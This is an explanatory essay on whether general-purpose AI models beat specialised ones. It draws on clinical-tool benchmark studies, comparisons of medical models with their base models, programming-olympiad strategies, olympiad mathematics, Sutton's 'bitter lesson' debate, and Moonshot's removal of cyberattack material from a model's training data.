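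Gaps in human knowledge mostly follow subject and experience, so other people can guess where they are. Few would ask a six-year-old about mortgages, and most would expect someone who can count red squares to still be able to count them when they are written as digits. A model's gaps can depend on the format of a question, which makes them much harder to anticipate. Doctors using MYCIN were supposed to supply the common sense and knew that the program had none, but people using a model that is right about nearly everything have less warning of when to step in.

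## Whether general-purpose models beat specialised ones

According to Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle, high competence comes from knowledge of the domain, which suggests that a system built for medicine should beat one built for everything. Researchers can now test this by giving both kinds of system the same questions. But "specialised" can mean several things. Developers may train a model on text from one subject, or connect it to a library that it searches before answering (retrieval). They may also write a strategy for one kind of task and use it with a model that they leave unchanged.

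### Two studies of clinical tools

In June 2026 Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer doctors' questions. It isn't clear exactly what makes these tools specialised. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature, but neither company has made its base model or training public, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

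The systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the American medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores longer answers against criteria written by doctors.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

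Claude and OpenEvidence are only three questions apart on MedQA, but the gaps on HealthBench are much larger. A third test used 100 questions that doctors had asked a language model. Twelve clinicians scored the answers without knowing which system had written each one. The general-purpose models again scored higher than the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

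The study's peer reviewers had pointed out that general-purpose models may have seen the public test questions and answers during training, and OpenEvidence made the same complaint. According to the epidemiologist Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*, the company also objected that HealthBench rewards style, citing an answer that scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. Kucharski also notes that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam. Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati argued in *Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, that such limited benchmarks could not support the study's conclusion.

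Most of these objections do not apply to the 100 real questions, which Vishwanath and colleagues added in response to peer review. Two outside experts told Spichak that this was the most compelling part of the study, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought the scoring would favour the more fluent models. UpToDate objected that nobody could reproduce the test because the researchers had published only a sample of the questions. OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product of their own and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

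Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. For each question, physicians in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one on accuracy and four other qualities. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons between OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence could search its own sources, and the other three could search the web.

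OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities, leading by 24.7 points on accuracy. This figure is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so it doesn't mean that 24.7% more of its answers were correct. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in 40%.

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy |
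|---|---|
| Main analysis (text of the answers only) | 24.7 |
| Answers shown with their citations | 35.7 |
| Only "much better" counted as a win | 9.6 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was the shorter one | 17.2 |
| Physicians without an OpenEvidence account | 22.6 |
| Questions from HealthBench instead | 14.1 |

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect against bias in the analysis, but they can't correct for which physicians chose to reply or which questions doctors take to OpenEvidence.

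The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. According to Feng and colleagues, the real questions in the earlier study came from an organisation's ChatGPT service. In each study, the winner was the kind of system the doctors had originally asked. Doctors might look up the answers to many of the sample questions from OpenEvidence in a reference work, such as what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass. Adam Rodman, the other outside expert, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups like drug doses and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

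But the studies also disagree about HealthBench, even though both used questions from the same source. Vishwanath and colleagues had a panel of three AI models mark answers against fixed criteria, and OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers side by side, and the physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of newer models. When Feng and colleagues gave the same task to AI models, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, but the AI judges still generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. This suggests that marking against fixed criteria may matter more than whether the judge is a person.

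Feng and colleagues have the better evidence on which answers specialists prefer when the questions are like those doctors ask OpenEvidence. Neither study measured patient outcomes, and Ghassemi told Spichak that there was not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### Knowing a guideline and using it

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems that know medical guidelines also apply them. They gave 1,536 problems in Chinese to eight general-purpose models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and the Chinese model Baichuan-M4. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an answer with a safety-critical error scores 0.

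| Kind of problem | Range of scores | Baichuan-M4 | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a guideline | 0.975–0.997 | – | – |
| Short cases that state the question and give the facts needed | 0.292–0.658 | 0.658 (1st) | 0.363 (7th) |
| Laboratory reports from real patients, with no problem stated | 0.182–0.447 | 0.374 (2nd) | 0.447 (1st) |

All ten systems had near-perfect knowledge of the guidelines, so any advantage from medical training must come from something else. On the laboratory reports, a system has to detect a problem and identify the guideline that applies. The systems earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying the relevant findings, but only about 16% for matching them to evidence and 16% for recommending next steps. Gick and Holyoak's participants showed a similar gap with the fortress story.

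The scoring exaggerates this gap. To earn points for matching evidence, an answer had to state a rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the instructions asked only for an interpretation of the case. A doctor who interpreted the report correctly without citing anything would lose these points too. The systems scored higher, at 37%, on applying the right rule to the patient.

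The two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second overall with scores of 0.563 and 0.449, but the general-purpose model Kimi-K3 almost matched OpenEvidence at 0.446. The medical systems also had different strengths, with OpenEvidence coming seventh on the short cases. Zhao and colleagues warn against generalising about medical systems from two examples, especially since they used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other systems through a programming interface.

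### Medical models and the general models inside them

Commercial tools differ from their rivals in too many ways to show what specialised training adds. A better test compares a medical model with the general-purpose model its developers started from. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran such comparisons on 19 medical tests with checkable answers, scoring each model by its average win rate against other models.

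| Medical model | General base model | Base model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The two MedGemma rows are the clearest evidence that medical training helps. Baichuan-M2's gain is harder to interpret because Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base model is not. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model here, but higher on open-ended questions (0.568 versus 0.516). For AntAngelMed, another medical model, Warner and colleagues report a gain from 0.517 to 0.552 in one place and from 0.487 to 0.489 in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

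A newer general-purpose model can soon match or beat an older one that was specialised. Qwen3 30B, which has no special medical training, scored 0.559 on the same tests, just ahead of Baichuan-M2. The leading general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.663, and the best medical model came eighth. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than comparable general-purpose ones on text from clinical practice. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on research papers instead of patient records.

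Medical training seems to help small models most. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights won 9% of its comparisons with a general-purpose model of 24 billion weights. After medical training, it won 31%. The same training made the larger model worse. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) also found that further medical training narrows the gap with larger general-purpose models, though more so when the model being trained is larger. In *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come* (2025), medical models that work with images often matched or beat larger general-purpose ones, but no model won on every test.

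Two studies of MedGemma tested whether giving a model source material can replace medical training. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of reviews that combine several medical studies. When the models worked from memory, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly better than those of the general-purpose Gemma. When both had source material, neither experts nor the AI judges found a significant difference. This suggests that the training mainly helped MedGemma remember medical facts.

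*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), by contrast, found that the smallest MedGemma answered 53.3% of the MedQA questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than the Gemma model of the same size. Retrieved passages did not significantly improve either model's score. Retrieval can replace specialised training only if it finds the facts the model needs, and these passages, which explained questions from a different exam, may often have lacked them.

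Specialised training can also weaken general skills. Warner and colleagues found that medical models and small models were more likely to fail to follow formatting instructions. The researchers had to write a more forgiving marking program so that correct answers would not count as wrong.

### Hand-made strategies in programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants write programs to solve six problems and may submit up to 50 attempts at each. Each problem is divided into subtasks and worth up to 100 points. Anyone can check a program by running it, so these results are harder to dispute than the medical ones.

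*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by OpenAI, compares two successors of its general-purpose reasoning model o1. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming problems and added a strategy that its staff had designed. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It generated random test inputs and ran the programs on them.
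3. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs, since these were probably solving the problem in the same way.
4. It ranked the groups with a scoring formula tuned on earlier contests.
5. It submitted the best program from the top groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

This system scored 213 points out of 600, while submitting 50 of its programs at random scored 156 on average. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems without the elaborate strategy, generating about 1,000 programs per problem and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

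During training, o3 developed some useful strategies. When it wrote a fast program that was hard to check, it often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs on small inputs. OpenAI's staff had designed o1-ioi's tests for a similar purpose, but nobody programmed o3 to do this.

On the contest website Codeforces, extra programming training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the full hand-made strategy raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without it, but OpenAI had also trained o3 much more, so the comparison doesn't show that the strategy was useless. With the same strategy, o3 might have done even better.

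Later systems show that such strategies can still raise scores substantially. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b without further training. They generated up to 5,000 programs per subtask and grouped them by their outputs, as OpenAI had. The model then compared programs from different groups in a tournament to decide which groups to submit first. This method scored 446.75 on the 2025 contest, compared with 300.10 for picking programs at random. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, much as OpenAI had done with o3, scored only 277.36, so a simple rule that works for one model may fail with another.

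Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised both the model and the strategy. They trained Nvidia's large Nemotron model on 477,642 worked solutions to programming problems. Their strategy is to submit ten varied programs, give the model the scores and ask for better programs, repeating this up to five times.

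| System | What was specialised | Contest | Score | Gold medal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Training and strategy | 2024 | 213 | about 360 |
| o3 | No hand-made contest strategy | 2024 | 395.64 | about 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strategy only | 2025 | 446.75 | 438.3 |
| Nemotron | Training and strategy | 2025 | 502 | 438.3 |
| Nemotron, contest version | Training and strategy | 2026 | 535.4 | 361.12 |

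In 2026 the best human contestant scored 498.27. The Nemotron system had the same limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was not an official contestant and the organisers did not supervise it.

On the 2025 problems, training raised Nemotron's single-attempt score from about 273 to 304. The five rounds of feedback then raised it to 502, so most of the improvement came from the strategy and the extra attempts it allowed. The general-purpose models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both outscored the specialised Nemotron on single attempts, at about 396 and 332 respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the solutions that Ficek and colleagues used for training.

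### From formal proofs to ordinary mathematics

In mathematics, general-purpose models caught up with specialised ones within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof had learned to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

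A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35, enough for gold, with language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. The 2025 problems were different, so the seven-point difference means little by itself. The fact that the new models worked without a translator is stronger evidence of generality, because the earlier systems had relied on one for part of their understanding of the problems.

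These general-purpose models had some specialised help. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. Formal systems had also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the 2025 problems in Lean, as many as either language model, and unlike theirs, its proofs could be checked by a computer.

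By late 2026 researchers were combining the two approaches. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the formal language Lean followed the next day. The Lean version served to check a proof that already existed, whereas AlphaProof had to search for its proofs in a formal language.

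### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton had predicted results like o3's. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on people's knowledge of a subject. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, building in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from more search or learning.

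Sutton's argument is about how knowledge gets into a program, and it doesn't imply that a program should know about many subjects. AlphaProof dealt only with mathematics, but it learned by searching for proofs and practising on a huge number of problems, as Sutton recommends. Cyc covered many subjects, but people wrote its knowledge by hand. One can accept both the bitter lesson and the Knowledge Principle by holding that experts need a lot of special knowledge and that programs should learn it for themselves.

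The programming results also make Sutton's distinction less clear. People designed the tournament around gpt-oss-120b, but they did so to make use of more computation. The score rose from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000. A hand-made strategy like this contains little knowledge about any particular problem and is closer to the general methods Sutton favours than to MYCIN's rules.

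The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that learning systems still depend heavily on human ingenuity. His example was image-recognition networks, which people designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so that the networks don't have to learn this separately for each position. The example is a good one, but it supports building in very general facts about the world more than writing down what a radiologist knows. Brooks also objected to the cost of ever more computing and data.

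Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019) that Sutton had paid too little attention to data. Learning works well when examples are plentiful, but when they are scarce, a system needs some built-in knowledge of how the subject works. This may help explain why o3 did not need a hand-made strategy. A computer can check a program immediately, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems. Nobody can check a new treatment plan that way, so medical knowledge is much harder to learn by trial and error.

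In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use enormous amounts of computing but also rely on human knowledge, in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, today's general-purpose models may turn out to be another example of the approach his essay criticised.

### Removing a subject from the training data

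Researchers can also measure the value of specialised knowledge by removing it. Removing one part of a system to find out what it contributes is called an ablation, and the Chinese company Moonshot did something similar for safety reasons. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its general-purpose model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

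The new model therefore kept 48 of its 57.5 points of improvement over its predecessor, or more than four-fifths, without the most directly relevant material. This is probably because much of hacking consists of programming, understanding networks and trying things patiently, all of which a model can learn from other material. But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would be a major drawback in a job where failures have serious consequences.

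There are several reasons not to treat this as a clean measurement:

- Removing a subject from training data is difficult. Books on defending computers describe attacks, and a filter may miss them or discard useful material on ordinary programming as well.
- The predecessor is a different model, and it presumably learned from some cyberattack material of its own. The 48 points could reflect better reasoning, more computing or better use of software tools.
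- A score of 90.5% is close to the maximum, so the test may understate how much the unfiltered model knew.
- This is one test. A task that depends on an obscure fact about one piece of equipment might suffer much more than a task that a good programmer can work out.

The result also depends on where a subject's boundary lies. Programming is more general than hacking but more specialised than common sense. If Moonshot had removed everything about computers, the model would probably have scored close to zero.

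### Specialised tools with a general core

In many of these comparisons, the specialised system was itself built from a general-purpose model or trained with the help of one. MedGemma is Gemma with medical training, and o1-ioi was o1 with programming training and a contest strategy. AlphaProof learned from problems that a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini had translated into formal language. Spichak reports that many hospitals are introducing assistants built on general-purpose models. It is unclear whether OpenEvidence is also built on one, because its base model is not public.

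Developers now often start with a general-purpose model and specialise it, whereas the builders of expert systems started with almost nothing. A medical model made this way begins with some knowledge of illness, death and cars, so it is much less likely than MYCIN to overlook that a patient can die during treatment.

With this arrangement, developers no longer have to choose between broad and specialised knowledge, but they do have to decide how much to invest in specialising a model that a better one may soon replace. Training has to be repeated for each new model. A library of medical papers or a strategy for choosing among programs can be reused with a new model, although the poor results from picking gpt-oss-120b's longest solutions show that the strategy may need adjusting.
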